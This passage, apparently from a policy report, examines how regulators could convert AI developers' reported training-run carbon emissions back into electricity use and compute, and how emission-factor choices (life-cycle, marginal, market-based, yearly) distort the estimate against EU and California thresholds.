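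Suppose a developer uses 10 GWh and reports life-cycle emissions, and a regulator divides those emissions by a direct factor. The table shows the electricity use the regulator would calculate for four invented grids, using the IPCC medians.

| Grid | Direct factor | Life-cycle factor | Reported carbon | Inferred electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All coal | 760 g/kWh | 820 g/kWh | 8,200 t | 10.8 GWh |
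| All gas | 370 g/kWh | 490 g/kWh | 4,900 t | 13.2 GWh |
| 70% nuclear, 28% hydro, 2% gas | 7.4 g/kWh | 24.9 g/kWh | 249 t | 34 GWh |
| 70% nuclear, 29.5% hydro, 0.5% gas | 1.85 g/kWh | 17.9 g/kWh | 179 t | 97 GWh |

Dividing a life-cycle carbon figure by a direct-emissions factor barely changes the electricity estimate on coal, but on gas the error would use up the 30% margin that the Commission allows providers. On the two clean grids, it multiplies the estimate by 3.4 and almost 10. The reverse mistake is more useful to a developer who wants to stay below a threshold. On the grid with the almost tenfold error, a developer who counted only direct emissions would report 18.5 tonnes. A regulator who divided that by the life-cycle factor would infer about 1 GWh, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would look like one of 10^24.

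A carbon figure can also include both embodied emissions and life-cycle emissions from electricity. If Lucie had trained on the grid with 2% gas, its footprint counted this way would have been about 23 tonnes. Dividing that by the direct emission factor gives almost six times the electricity the run used.

On a grid with no coal or gas, a life-cycle factor helps the regulator. Direct emissions there are zero however much electricity a developer uses, so a direct figure contains no information about the run. Life-cycle emissions still rise with every kilowatt-hour, but the regulator needs an accurate factor to infer electricity use from them. If a developer on nuclear power used a factor of 6 g/kWh, in line with UNECE, and the regulator used the IPCC's 12, the regulator would infer half the true electricity.

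Hydroelectric power is harder still, because the IPCC's life-cycle values run from 1 to 2,200 g/kWh. According to the IEA, the extreme estimates come from studies that count the greenhouse gases released when a reservoir floods land. Estimates for natural gas also change after publication. The IEA revises its methane figures as satellites and measurement campaigns detect new leaks, and its 2025 edition changed them for dozens of countries, including the United States. A regulator therefore needs to know which edition of the factors the developer used.

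Grid losses add a smaller error. To account for them, the IEA multiplies a grid's life-cycle intensity by the percentage of electricity lost and adds the result to the intensity, so a 6% loss would raise the coal factor from 820 to 869 g/kWh. The data centre's meter doesn't record the lost electricity. If the developer's carbon figure includes emissions from it, the regulator has to use the higher factor too, or the result will be 6% too high.

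### Why environmental studies should still count everything

Life-cycle accounting is the right method for environmental questions. A developer can cut its electricity use by replacing its chips every two years with more efficient ones, but manufacturing the new chips has its own environmental impact. Morand and colleagues call this impact shifting, and an account of electricity alone would record only the improvement. Direct emission factors are also incomplete, because they count nuclear, wind and solar power all as zero and leave out the methane that escapes before gas reaches a power station. For Lucie, leaving out manufacturing would omit almost half the emissions.

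Bashir and colleagues argue that whether to count embodied emissions should depend on the decision the carbon figure informs. They would include them when a company discloses its footprint, but leave them out when an operator decides where to run a job, because the factory has already emitted that carbon and the decision can't change it. A regulator inferring training compute should also leave them out, because emissions from making the chips are not evidence of what the chips did during the run.

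Itemised reports can again serve both purposes. Bashir and colleagues recommend reporting energy alongside carbon so that readers can tell an efficient model from one trained on a clean grid. A regulator would also need the emission factor, the life-cycle stages it covers, and a separate figure for embodied emissions. BLOOM's researchers published the electricity, the emission factor and the embodied emissions, so anyone can break down their 50.5-tonne total. Mistral's statement gives neither the electricity nor the emission factor, so its 20.4 kilotonnes can't be converted reliably into kilowatt-hours.

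## Which emission factor should convert carbon back into electricity?

The right emission factor is the one the developer used. If the developer has not published it, the regulator has to guess, and plausible guesses can differ by a factor of 35.

Suppose a developer reports 2,000 tonnes of CO2e for a training run but doesn't state the emission factor. The table converts this figure into electricity using five emission factors, then converts the electricity into operations at 1.8 picojoules each, the value for an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation. The calculation treats all the electricity as having gone to the chips.

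| Emission factor | Electricity | Training compute | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 kg/kWh | 2.9 GWh | 6 × 10^24 FLOP | Below the EU threshold |
| 0.4 kg/kWh | 5 GWh | 10^25 FLOP | At the EU threshold |
| 0.1 kg/kWh | 20 GWh | 4 × 10^25 FLOP | Between the two thresholds |
| 0.04 kg/kWh | 50 GWh | 10^26 FLOP | At California's threshold |
| 0.02 kg/kWh | 100 GWh | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Above California's threshold |

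A factor of 0.7 is plausible for a grid that runs mainly on coal, and 0.02 is close to the factor Lucie's researchers used for France. Without the factor, the regulator cannot tell whether the run falls under the EU's stricter rules, California's law or neither.

### Which area the factor covers

An average emission factor covers the power stations in an area, either a whole country or part of its grid. A national factor is enough to compare countries, but a sub-national one better reflects the electricity a particular data centre uses. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a proposed framework for companies' carbon accounts, reports that carbon intensity varies more than fivefold between subregions of the United States. If one subregion were at 0.15 kg/kWh and another at 0.75, the 2,000 tonnes would correspond to 13 GWh in the first and 2.7 GWh in the second.

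Knowing the area still leaves the question of imports. A production factor averages only the plants inside the area, while a consumption factor also accounts for electricity that crosses its borders. Take a region that generates 80% of its electricity at 0.1 kg/kWh and imports the rest from a neighbour at 0.8:

production factor = 0.1 kg/kWh

consumption factor = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.24 kg/kWh

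The 2,000 tonnes would convert to 20 GWh with the production factor and 8.3 GWh with the consumption factor. A production factor suits an inventory of what the region's power stations emit, but a consumption factor is better for describing the electricity its customers use.

Calculating a consumption factor for a real grid takes more work, because electricity from many plants mixes before it reaches users. Pourahmadi, Corradi and Pinson (2025), in *Synergies between AI Computing and Power Systems*, describe flow tracing, a method that assumes power from different plants divides proportionally as it flows through the network. They say that most emerging standards favour flow-traced factors because the data are widely available and others can check the result. Corradi has also written for Electricity Maps, a company that supplies such factors.

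*Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation* (2025) describes a proposed order of preference for emission factors from the Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol, which publishes some of the most widely used standards for corporate carbon accounts. Companies would choose the most precise location first and the most precise time second, and would prefer consumption factors to production factors. A company choosing between an hourly national factor and a yearly local one would use the local one. The same order makes sense for a regulator who has to guess, since the wrong subregion can cause a larger error than the wrong month.

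### Yearly and hourly factors

A yearly factor is one number for all the electricity a grid supplied that year. It suits annual reports and is easy for outsiders to look up, but it changes from year to year. An hourly factor reflects how the grid changes with demand and the weather. West, Moawad and colleagues (2026), whose *Ichnos+* tool estimates the footprint of scientific computing, recommend the most detailed factor available for the time and place.

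More detail makes the carbon figure more accurate but harder to reverse. A developer using hourly factors calculates:

carbon figure = Σ (electricity in each hour × factor for that hour)

The regulator sees only the run's total emissions. Dividing that total by the average of the hourly factors over the run gives the right electricity figure if the run used the same amount every hour, but the result is too low if the developer ran more of the work in clean hours. Suppose the grid is at 0.2 kg/kWh for half of each day and 0.4 for the other half, and the run uses three quarters of its electricity in the clean half. Its effective factor is 0.25, so 2,000 tonnes corresponds to 8 GWh. A regulator who divides by the grid's average of 0.3 gets 6.7 GWh.

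That error is probably rare for large training runs, because leaving expensive chips idle for half the day would cost more than most developers would accept. Using a factor from the wrong season is a more likely error. Shi and Yan (2026), in *One number per hour is not enough*, studied PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States, whose area includes Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. PJM's monthly average in 2025 was between 0.27 and 0.30 kg/kWh in spring and autumn and reached 0.36 in July. If a run took place in a month when the average was 0.27 and the regulator used July's factor, the electricity estimate would be 25% too low.

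### Average and marginal factors

The average factor shares out all of a grid's emissions among its customers according to how much electricity they use. The marginal factor estimates how much emissions would change if demand changed:

average factor = total emissions ÷ total electricity used

marginal factor = change in emissions ÷ change in electricity used

Accountants use the average emission factor because the emissions it assigns to each customer add up to the grid's actual total. The marginal factor measures the emissions caused by extra demand, so it is suited to decisions such as whether to run a job now or tonight. When a data centre switches on, nuclear plants and wind farms usually generate the same amount as before, and a gas or coal plant burns more fuel to supply the extra electricity.

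Average and marginal factors differ widely on the PJM grid. Shi and Yan modelled its 682 gas, coal and other fossil-fuel units for every hour of 2025, assuming that the cheapest available plants run first. In January the average factor was 0.35 kg/kWh, but an additional 100 MW of demand added 0.65 kg for each extra kilowatt-hour. In July the figures were 0.36 and 0.69. With January's values, 2,000 tonnes corresponds to 5.7 GWh if the developer used the average factor and 3.1 GWh if it used the marginal one. At 1.8 picojoules per operation, that is 1.1 × 10^25 or 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so the run appears to cross the EU threshold only with the average factor.

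A regulator who mistook a marginal carbon figure for an average one would make the opposite error. According to Shi and Yan, a constant 100 MW load caused 48,250 tonnes of CO2 in January, but average-based accounting would assign it only 25,780 tonnes. Dividing the larger number by the average factor would give almost twice the electricity the load actually used.

### Location-based and market-based figures

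Accountants call the emissions from a company's purchased electricity "Scope 2". The GHG Protocol's 2015 guidance has companies calculate them in two ways. Its *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) defines both. The location-based method uses the average intensity of the grids where the company operates. The market-based method uses the electricity contracts the company has chosen, so a company can lower its total by signing a long-term agreement with a wind farm or buying renewable electricity certificates.

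If the contracts are for sources that count as zero-emission, the market-based calculation is:

market-based carbon = (electricity used − electricity covered by contracts) × factor for the rest

When the contracts cover all the electricity a developer used, its market-based emissions are zero, so runs of 3 GWh and 300 GWh would both appear as zero tonnes. The regulator cannot recover the electricity use by dividing by the effective emission factor, because that is zero too.

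Figures slightly above zero are nearly as bad. The table shows how much electricity 2,000 tonnes could represent if the uncovered electricity has a factor of 0.5 kg/kWh.

| Share covered by contracts | Total electricity | Compute at 1.8 pJ per operation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 GWh | 8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 50% | 8 GWh | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 90% | 40 GWh | 8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 95% | 80 GWh | 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP |

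The same carbon figure implies twice as much electricity if contracts cover 95% of use rather than 90%. The regulator would therefore need the exact share, but contracts usually cover a company's total use, not a single training run.

The factor for the rest is also uncertain. Companies are supposed to use the "residual mix", which leaves out clean electricity that other customers have already claimed. This factor is usually higher than the grid average because most of the claimed electricity is renewable, according to *Catalyzing System-level Decarbonization* (2025). But many places have no published residual mix, and companies there may use the grid average instead.

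A data centre's electricity contracts need not match the electricity it physically uses. The GHG Protocol notes that, under the current rules, a building in California can cover its night-time use with certificates from generators in Texas that ran during the day. A regulator therefore cannot work out a market-based factor from the data centre's location.

The location-based figure is much more useful here because contracts do not affect it and the regulator can usually find the grid's emission factor. A company that reports a market-based figure of zero may well have calculated the location-based figure too, as Meta did for its Llama models. The regulator should ask for the location-based figure for each training run, since the accounting rules only require company-wide totals.

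### Where the revision of the Scope 2 rules stands

The GHG Protocol is revising the 2015 guidance, and its most disputed proposal would make it harder to report zero emissions. Large companies would have to match their contracts to their electricity use hourly instead of annually, and the contracted power would have to come from plants that could plausibly supply their grid. Smaller companies could keep matching annually.

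The consultation ran from October 2025 to January 2026 and drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries. GHG Protocol reports low support for hourly matching as proposed, especially among companies and industry groups. Critics said the cost and paperwork could discourage companies from voluntarily buying clean power. Supporters wanted claims to reflect when and where companies use electricity, so that their purchases would fund new plants where they are needed.

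The GHG Protocol's standards board responded in July 2026 by trying to satisfy both groups. In a straw poll, a supermajority favoured developing two separate market-based metrics, according to the minutes (GHG Protocol, *Independent Standard Board*, 2026). One would require both matching by time and place and a link to new clean generation. The other would keep yearly matching and allow purchases over a wide area or without geographic limits. The board has not decided whether companies would have to report both.

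No new rule will apply soon. GHG Protocol (2026) plans to publish a joint standard with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in the last quarter of 2028, after another consultation in the second quarter of 2027. The previous target was late 2027, and Trellis attributes the delay to the partnership with ISO and the volume of comments. In October 2026, *Carbon Accounting May Be the Most Important Climate Fight You've Never Heard* (Worland, 2026) described the rules for attributing emissions as a subject of unusually passionate infighting, so the timetable could slip again.

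Other organisations may adopt hourly data sooner. *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs* (Wright, 2026) reported in November that the Science Based Targets initiative, which sets criteria for corporate climate targets, will make major electricity users disclose how closely their use matches renewable generation each hour.

Hourly matching would only partly help a regulator. Suppose a data centre uses 10 GWh and its owner buys certificates for 10 GWh of solar power. Yearly matching gives market-based emissions of zero. If the solar panels cover only 35% of the use hour by hour, hourly matching leaves 6.5 GWh, which at 0.5 kg/kWh is 3,250 tonnes. Dividing by the same factor returns 6.5 GWh, which is a useful lower bound, but the regulator would need the matching percentage to find the other 3.5 GWh. If yearly matching is still allowed, companies will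 still be able to report zero emissions under that metric.

The proposed changes to the location-based method matter more for recovering electricity. Companies would have to use the most precise factor that is free, public and from a credible source, provided they have equally detailed data on their own electricity use. This would considerably narrow the range of factors the regulator has to consider, but some uncertainty would remain because, as respondents to the consultation pointed out, some companies might buy more detailed data than the rules require.

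### The dispute over marginal factors

In July 2025, the same board voted seven to four against including routine reporting of marginal emissions in the Scope 2 consultation, but approved the location-based and market-based proposals by ten votes to one, according to GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026). Some members doubted that companies could calculate appropriate marginal rates. The board passed the work to another group, which is developing separate statements on the effects of companies' actions.

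Supporters of marginal factors want to measure the emissions caused by a change in demand. *CATS* (2026), a study of when to run data-centre jobs, uses them because only the marginal plants adjust their output when demand changes. A region with plenty of nuclear power and a low average factor may still meet extra demand with coal, so moving a job there could raise emissions. Shi and Yan cite a test on a simulated grid in which shifting load by marginal factors was the only strategy that cut total emissions. Shifting by average factors left them almost unchanged or slightly higher.

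Bernhard and Yardimci (2026), in *Routing LLM Inference to the Cleanest Grid in Real Time*, used marginal factors to route language model requests on real hardware, with software from their own company, Solyx AI. The software sent requests to whichever of two sites, in Arizona and Virginia, had the lower marginal emissions. Over about 48 hours, estimated emissions per request were 1.45% lower than with the company's normal routing. In a simulation of a full year across 19 US regions, the saving was about 51%, which they describe as an upper bound because the simulated router had no forecasting errors. Both savings were calculated with marginal factors, so they don't show whether the factors themselves are accurate.

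Wiesner and Kao (2025) express those doubts in *Moving Beyond Marginal Carbon Intensity*. Nobody can observe which plant would have responded to a small change in demand, so data providers estimate it with models, and the estimates can differ widely between models. WattTime, a major provider of marginal data, acknowledges that it has no ground truth to test against. Wiesner and Kao therefore consider marginal data unsuitable for accounting, because an auditor could not verify the result.

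Wiesner and Kao also reject marginal factors for deciding when to use electricity. In their example, a coal plant that is slow to change its output produces more power than the grid needs between 3 and 8 a.m. Using the surplus would cause no extra emissions, but the marginal factor is high, which discourages customers from using it. A low marginal factor also doesn't show how much more electricity customers can use before another plant has to start. They would rather have grid operators publish the amount of surplus power.

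The objection about quantity finds support in Shi and Yan's results, although they think scheduling needs some kind of marginal signal. In one hour of January 2025, the marginal plant on the PJM grid burned coal and emitted 0.96 kg/kWh, but could supply only another 47.5 MW. A cleaner gas plant at 0.40 would have met the rest of a 100 MW increase:

0.475 × 0.96 + 0.525 × 0.40 ≈ 0.67 kg/kWh

Shi and Yan give 0.66 from unrounded data, so the marginal factor overstated the effect by 45%. For an increase of 1 GW, in every month except July, the marginal factor was off by more than 10% in 60–83% of hours. They propose a separate factor for each size and direction of change.

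Supporters of marginal factors have the better argument about moving load, because an average factor does not describe how the grid responds to the change. *A Cherry-Picking Approach to Large Load Shaping for More Effective Carbon Reduction* (2026) similarly describes averages as good for accounting but poor for planning the next day's load. The critics are right that a single marginal number is often too crude, but Wiesner and Kao themselves accept that the field needs some kind of marginal metric.

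Only the critics' point about accounting matters for recovering kilowatt-hours, because the regulator needs the factor the developer used, not the training run's effect on the grid. An average factor is easier to find and check because it comes from records of actual generation. Marginal factors are also harder to guess after the fact. *A Systematic Evaluation of the Potential of Carbon-Aware Execution for Scientific Workflows* (2025) compared two days in January 2023, one week apart, and found that the average factor followed a similar pattern on both days while the marginal factor varied widely.

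A developer's marginal carbon figure can fall as its electricity use rises, because marginal emission rates are sometimes negative. PJM publishes a marginal rate every five minutes, and network congestion made it negative in nearly 5% of intervals in January and July 2025 at a data-centre site in Ashburn, Virginia. To convert a marginal figure back into electricity, the regulator would need to know which data provider the developer had used. It would also need the run's electricity use over time and the right version of the data, because WattTime may revise its past estimates.

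### Data centres with their own power supply

None of these grid factors applies to electricity that a data centre generates itself, because grid averages exclude electricity that never passes through the public grid. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* reports that about 30% of planned US data-centre capacity is intended to generate power on site, and that natural gas will fuel nearly three quarters of this on-site generation.

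A site with gas turbines needs a factor for those turbines. Simple gas turbines at PJM's power stations emit a median of 0.57 kg/kWh, with most between 0.46 and 0.83. Combined-cycle plants, which use the turbine's waste heat to generate more electricity, have a median of 0.38. If 2,000 tonnes came from a typical simple turbine, the site used 3.5 GWh. A regulator who applied PJM's average of 0.35 would infer 5.7 GWh, 63% too much.

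Emissions from on-site power can also be in a different part of the company's accounts. If the data centre's operator owns the turbines, their emissions normally belong to Scope 1, the category for fuel a company burns itself. Suppose a run uses 10 GWh, of which 6 GWh come from the operator's own turbines and 4 GWh from the grid:

| Source | Electricity | Factor | Emissions | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
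| On-site turbines | 6 GWh | 0.57 kg/kWh | 3,420 t | Scope 1 |
| Grid | 4 GWh | 0.35 kg/kWh | 1,400 t | Scope 2 |

A regulator who saw only the Scope 2 figure would infer 4 GWh and miss more than half of the run's electricity. Dividing the full 4,820 tonnes by the grid factor would give 13.8 GWh, which is too high. If another company owns the turbines and sells the power under contract, the emissions come under market-based Scope 2, and accountants have no established way to pass the turbines' emission rate on to the data centre's customers.

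Even a data centre that normally uses the grid can suddenly switch to backup power. On 22 July 2026, a transmission line fault in Northern Virginia moved about 3.8 GW of data-centre load to on-site backup supplies, the largest such event in PJM's history, according to Shi and Yan. A regulator using grid records would miss 3.8 GWh for every hour at that level, and PJM's average emission factor would not apply to that electricity. A few hours of backup power would hardly change the total for a run lasting months, but a site that relies on its own turbines needs separate figures for the whole run.

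If a developer generates its electricity from gas on site, a regulator could check the developer's carbon figure against the gas supplier's delivery records, because the amount of gas burned largely determines the carbon emitted. The regulator could then use the turbines' efficiency to estimate the electricity generated. This check isn't possible for a dedicated nuclear plant or solar farm.

### Publishing the electricity and the factor

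The simplest remedy is for developers to publish the kilowatt-hours next to the carbon figure, along with the emission factor that connects them. Like Bashir and colleagues, *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* recommends, for environmental reasons, reporting electricity alongside emissions. Its framework covers companies that buy AI services, but a regulator could also use these two numbers to check a training run.

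For the 2,000-tonne run, a complete entry might be "5.7 GWh at 0.35 kg/kWh, PJM average for January 2025, location-based". The regulator could then use the 5.7 GWh directly, which would eliminate the 35-fold range caused by the unknown factor. It could also use the other details to check the entry quickly, because the electricity multiplied by the factor should equal the carbon figure, and the factor should match a public source. If the run used several sites or the developer's own turbines, the developer would need a separate entry for each supply.

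This would catch copying errors and unsuitable factors, but not an electricity figure that was wrong from the start. The regulator's conversion of electricity into operations would also still be uncertain.

Developers may object that the energy used in training is commercially sensitive, and the framework recognizes that they have legitimate reasons to protect such data. Regulators do not need the data to be public, so a developer could instead state the emission factor beside the energy entry in its Annex XI documentation.

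## How much does a grid's carbon intensity change from year to year?

The average emission factor of the US grid fell by 9% between 2020 and 2024, while France's fell by 63% between 2022 and 2025. So even a regulator who knows which grid supplied a training run and which kind of factor the developer used can badly misjudge the run's electricity use by choosing a factor from the wrong year.

### France after the 2022 reactor outages

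Nuclear plants generate about two thirds of France's electricity. Many reactors were out of service in 2022, and emissions from power generation rose. According to RTE, the French grid operator, emissions fell by almost a third the following year, mainly because nuclear output recovered. Better weather also raised hydroelectric output in 2023 and 2024.

| Year | Nowtricity | Direct emissions, from RTE's totals |
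|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 73 g/kWh | about 53 g/kWh |
| 2023 | 39 g/kWh | 33 g/kWh |
| 2024 | 27 g/kWh | 22 g/kWh |
| 2025 | 27 g/kWh | 19.6 g/kWh |

The first column comes from Nowtricity, a website that tracks grid emissions. In the second, the 2025 value was published by RTE, and each earlier value is RTE's figure for total emissions divided by the electricity generated that year. The values differ between the two columns, but in both the 2022 factor is about 2.7 times the 2025 factor.

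Carbon intensity figures for different years are comparable only if they come from the same series. For 2025, RTE gives 19.6 g/kWh for direct emissions and 29.0 for the life cycle. Electricity Maps' *Electricity Grid Review 2025* gives 32.0 with imports included, compared with Electricity Maps' figure of 33.5 for 2024. A regulator who took 2024 from Electricity Maps and 2025 from RTE's direct figure would calculate a 41% fall, although neither source shows a change of more than about 10%.

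### Why low-carbon grids swing most

The same outage changes a clean grid's factor far more, in percentage terms, than a dirty one's. Suppose gas plants replace nuclear plants for 5% of a grid's electricity. With the IPCC's direct factor for gas, the grid's factor rises by:

0.05 × 370 g/kWh = 18.5 g/kWh

That would almost double France's 2025 factor of 19.6 g/kWh, but would raise the US average of 341 by only 5%.

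Drought has a similar effect on grids that depend on hydroelectric power. Dams supplied 60% of Brazil's electricity in 2023 and 55% in 2024, according to Climate Analytics' *What is Brazil's pathway to limit global warming to 1.5°C?*. Power-sector emissions dipped in 2020, then rebounded because drought cut hydroelectric output and gas plants made up the difference. Canal Solar, a Brazilian trade publication, reported that Brazil's power emissions then fell more in 2022 than any other country's. In the same report, Felipe Barcellos e Silva of the Brazilian energy institute IEMA said that 2021 and 2022 would lead to very different conclusions if analysed in isolation. Ember's *Brazil* (2024) attributes record-low fossil generation in February 2023 to both rainy weather and strong growth in wind and solar.

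Portugal also has many dams, and its official factors have moved up and down in a way that suggests changing rainfall. These are the mainland values from Agência Portuguesa do Ambiente's *Fator de Emissão da Eletricidade* (2025):

| Year | Factor | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 255 g/kWh | −3% |
| 2015 | 329 g/kWh | +29% |
| 2016 | 268 g/kWh | −19% |
| 2017 | 339 g/kWh | +26% |

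The last column is also the error in the electricity use a regulator would infer if the developer used the factor for the year of the run and the regulator used the one for the year before. All four errors are smaller than 30%, though the one for 2015 is close. The change from 2009 to 2010 was larger, when intensity fell by a third, from 367 to 245 g/kWh.

These swings occur around a long decline. Portugal's factor was 526 g/kWh in 2005 and fell by an average of almost 8% a year through 2014. New power plants and plant closures usually cause such declines. RTE attributes France's progress in the 2010s to the growth of wind and solar power and the gradual closure of coal and oil plants, some of which gas replaced. If a grid's factor falls at Portugal's average rate, using a two-year-old factor makes the inferred electricity use about 15% too low.

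### Coal, gas and imports

The US average has changed much less. It fell from 373 g/kWh in 2020 (Enviraj, *Country-wise Electricity Grid Greenhouse Gas Emission Factors*) to 341 in 2024 (Climatiq, *Electricity supplied from grid*, 2026). Both figures come from eGRID, the Environmental Protection Agency's database of power-plant emissions.

Comparing two years that are four years apart can miss a swing in between. ERM's *Benchmarking Air Emissions of the 100 Largest Electric Power Producers* (2024) shows that coal generation rose significantly from 2020 to 2021, then fell in 2023 to its lowest level since 1967. Gas generation reached a record in 2023. Because coal generation rose in 2021, that year's factor may have been higher than the 2020 one, and the full range may be wider than 9%.

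Fuel prices can cause such shifts without anyone building or closing a plant. When gas becomes expensive, companies run their coal plants more. If coal replaced gas for 10% of a grid's electricity, the factor would rise by 0.1 × (760 − 370) = 39 g/kWh, or 11% of the US average.

A regulator checking a training run at the Texas OLMo cluster would want the carbon intensity of the state's own grid. EPA's *Summary Data* (2025) gives about 336 g/kWh for 2023, which happens to be within 2% of the national figure for 2024.

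Imports affect the carbon intensity of a country's electricity most when the country is short of power. France was a net exporter almost 99% of the time in 2025, so the direct emission factor was nearly the same for the electricity it consumed (20.0 g/kWh) as for the electricity it generated (19.6 g/kWh). The gap can widen in years when French plants can't meet demand and France imports from countries with dirtier grids. A regulator who uses a production factor would miss that part of the year-to-year change.

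### How much electricity one carbon figure implies

In the earlier example, a developer reports 2,000 tonnes without giving the emission factor. The next table shows how much electricity that implies at each grid's highest and lowest factors, and how much training compute that electricity would supply at 1.8 picojoules per operation, again assuming the chips use all of it.

| Grid | Highest factor | Lowest factor | Electricity | Training compute | Highest ÷ lowest |
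|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 73 g/kWh (2022) | 27 g/kWh (2025) | 27–74 GWh | 5.5 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.7 |
| Brazil | 130 g/kWh (2021) | 66 g/kWh (IEA, 2025 edition) | 15–30 GWh | 3.1 × 10^25 to 6.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.0 |
| Portugal | 339 g/kWh (2017) | 255 g/kWh (2014) | 5.9–7.8 GWh | 1.2 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.3 |
| United States | 373 g/kWh (2020) | 341 g/kWh (2024) | 5.4–5.9 GWh | 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.1 |

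The Brazilian row is the least reliable. Its high value comes from Enviraj, which credits the research group Climate Transparency, and its low value comes from ABB's *2025 Electricity Emission Factors*, which reproduces the IEA's numbers, so some of the twofold difference may be due to different methods.

The US swing would fit within the Commission's 30% margin, but Portugal's slightly exceeds it and France's far exceeds it. In France, the run appears to fall above or below California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP depending on the year chosen. The margin also has to cover every other error in the estimate.

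### Factors arrive late

A regulator often can't get the right year's factor when the run ends, because nobody has published it yet.

| Source | Latest year covered | Published | Delay after the end of that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ember, through Our World in Data | 2025 | April 2026 | 4 months |
| EPA, eGRID2023 | 2023 | January 2025 | 12 months |
| Agência Portuguesa do Ambiente | 2023 | May 2025 | 17 months |
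| Cornerstone, using eGRID2024 | 2024 | May 2026 | 17 months |

According to an EPA (2024) presentation, each year's source data for eGRID's US emission factors become final the following September, and eGRID then takes about four months to prepare. On that schedule, the factor for a run in mid-2026 would come out in January 2028.

EPA missed its planned January 2026 release of eGRID2024. Its *Detailed Data* (2025) page, last updated on 20 May 2026, still listed 2023 data as the newest. Six days later, an outside group, the Cornerstone Sustainability Data Initiative, published *Emission Factors Hub 2026* (2026), which follows EPA's methodology and takes its electricity factors from eGRID2024. US developers can now reasonably use either EPA's 2023 factors or Cornerstone's 2024 ones, so a regulator can't assume that everyone has the same "latest" value.

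Ember publishes sooner than eGRID, but its factors cover life-cycle emissions, according to Our World in Data's *Lifecycle carbon intensity of electricity generation* (2026), while eGRID leaves out both life-cycle emissions and imports. This difference can easily exceed a year's change in carbon intensity. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) gives a life-cycle value of 384 g/kWh for the United States, 13% above the eGRID average for 2024. Switching to Ember could therefore add more error than it removes.

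Data for some grids come out sooner. Brazil's science ministry, MCTI (2025), releases the national grid's average emission factors every month. RTE also publishes provisional data quickly, but warns that they are less accurate than metering data because they rely partly on estimates.

### Revisions and misleading dates

Carbon intensity figures can change after publication. EPA revised eGRID2023 two days after its release and again five months later. According to EPA, the first revision changed the biomass emissions and therefore the subregional and national emission factors. Electricity Maps (2025) may also update past years, but it keeps older versions available by date, so a regulator can look up the value the developer saw.

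A carbon intensity figure may describe a different year from the one in its title. Climatiq labels its US factor as reported for 2026, though the factor describes 2024. ABB's list is labeled 2025 and gives France 41.3 g/kWh, well above the 2025 figures from RTE, Nowtricity and Electricity Maps, so it probably describes an earlier year. If a developer calculated the emissions of a 2025 run with Nowtricity's 27 g/kWh and the regulator converted them back to electricity with ABB's 41.3 g/kWh, the result would be 35% too low.

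Carbon calculators add their own delays. When the software company EnergyCAP loaded the 2022 eGRID factors in June 2024, it warned customers that the update would change their past results. EnergyCAP's *eGrid Factors Update* (2024) also explains how to keep using the old factor, so two customers with identical meter readings could report different emissions for the same month.

EPA lists no eGRID edition for 2011, 2013, 2015 or 2017, which is a further problem for older training runs. Software has to fill these gaps with data from a neighbouring year. Envizi's *Managed Emission Factors* appears to apply 2010 data to 2011 and 2012 data to 2013.

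### Runs that cross into a new year

A run that begins in October and ends in January needs two yearly factors, weighted by the electricity used in each year. Suppose a French run used three quarters of its electricity in 2022 and the rest in 2023. With Nowtricity's values, its factor is:

0.75 × 73 + 0.25 × 39 = 64.5 g/kWh

A regulator who applied the 2023 factor to the whole run, because the run ended that year, would overestimate the electricity used by 65%. Applying only the 2022 factor would underestimate it by 12%.

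Even the weighted value may be too low for a winter run. RTE reports that France's carbon intensity was below 15 g/kWh for almost half of 2025 but peaked at 58 g/kWh, and that such peaks occur mainly in winter. If the developer used hourly or monthly factors, the effective factor for a run from November to February would be higher than either yearly average.

### When the developer used an old factor

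Dividing a developer's reported emissions by the factor it used recovers its electricity use, even if that factor is out of date. Suppose a developer used 10 GWh in France in 2024 but reported 730 tonnes because it only had the 2022 factor of 73 g/kWh. A regulator who divided by the more accurate 2024 factor of 27 g/kWh would infer 27 GWh instead of 10.

The factors for BLOOM and Lucie, 57 and 21.7 g/kWh, show how easily this could happen at a single computing centre. Lucie's factor almost exactly matches the 2024 figure implied by RTE's totals. A regulator who used BLOOM's factor to convert the 11.3 tonnes of emissions from Lucie's electricity into energy would get 198 MWh instead of 520. The two factors may also have been calculated differently, but the grid had certainly become cleaner between the two projects.

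A developer who wants to report low emissions has some choice over which edition of the grid's carbon intensity factor to use. On a grid that is getting cleaner, the newest factor is normally the lowest. If the developer uses the newest factor and the regulator converts the reported emissions back to electricity with an older, higher one, the regulator will underestimate the size of the training run.

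Researchers choose which year's emission factors to use according to what they are studying. *Counting Carbon* (Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia, 2023) estimated the emissions of 95 models from 2012 to 2021 using the average factor for the year each model was trained, because grids change over time. Garland and Heneghan instead hold current factors constant in their projections of universities' AI use to 2030, which keeps the scenarios simple and easier to compare. Any change in projected emissions on a given supply then comes from how much AI people use, not from an uncertain forecast of the grid. RTE applies today's emission factor for each type of plant to every year since 1950, so its historical series reflects changes in the mix of plants but not in their efficiency. These choices are reasonable for studying trends, and they lead to incorrect estimates of electricity use only if someone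 later divides the resulting emissions by a different factor.

Despite yearly changes in carbon intensity, readers can recover electricity use from reported emissions if the developer publishes the factor it used, along with the year and edition. In the example above, dividing 730 tonnes by the same 73 g/kWh gives the original 10 GWh. On clean grids, the developer should also avoid rounding the factor. Rounding France's 0.027 kg/kWh to 0.03 would shift the result by 10%, while rounding Portugal's 0.339 to 0.34 would hardly change it.

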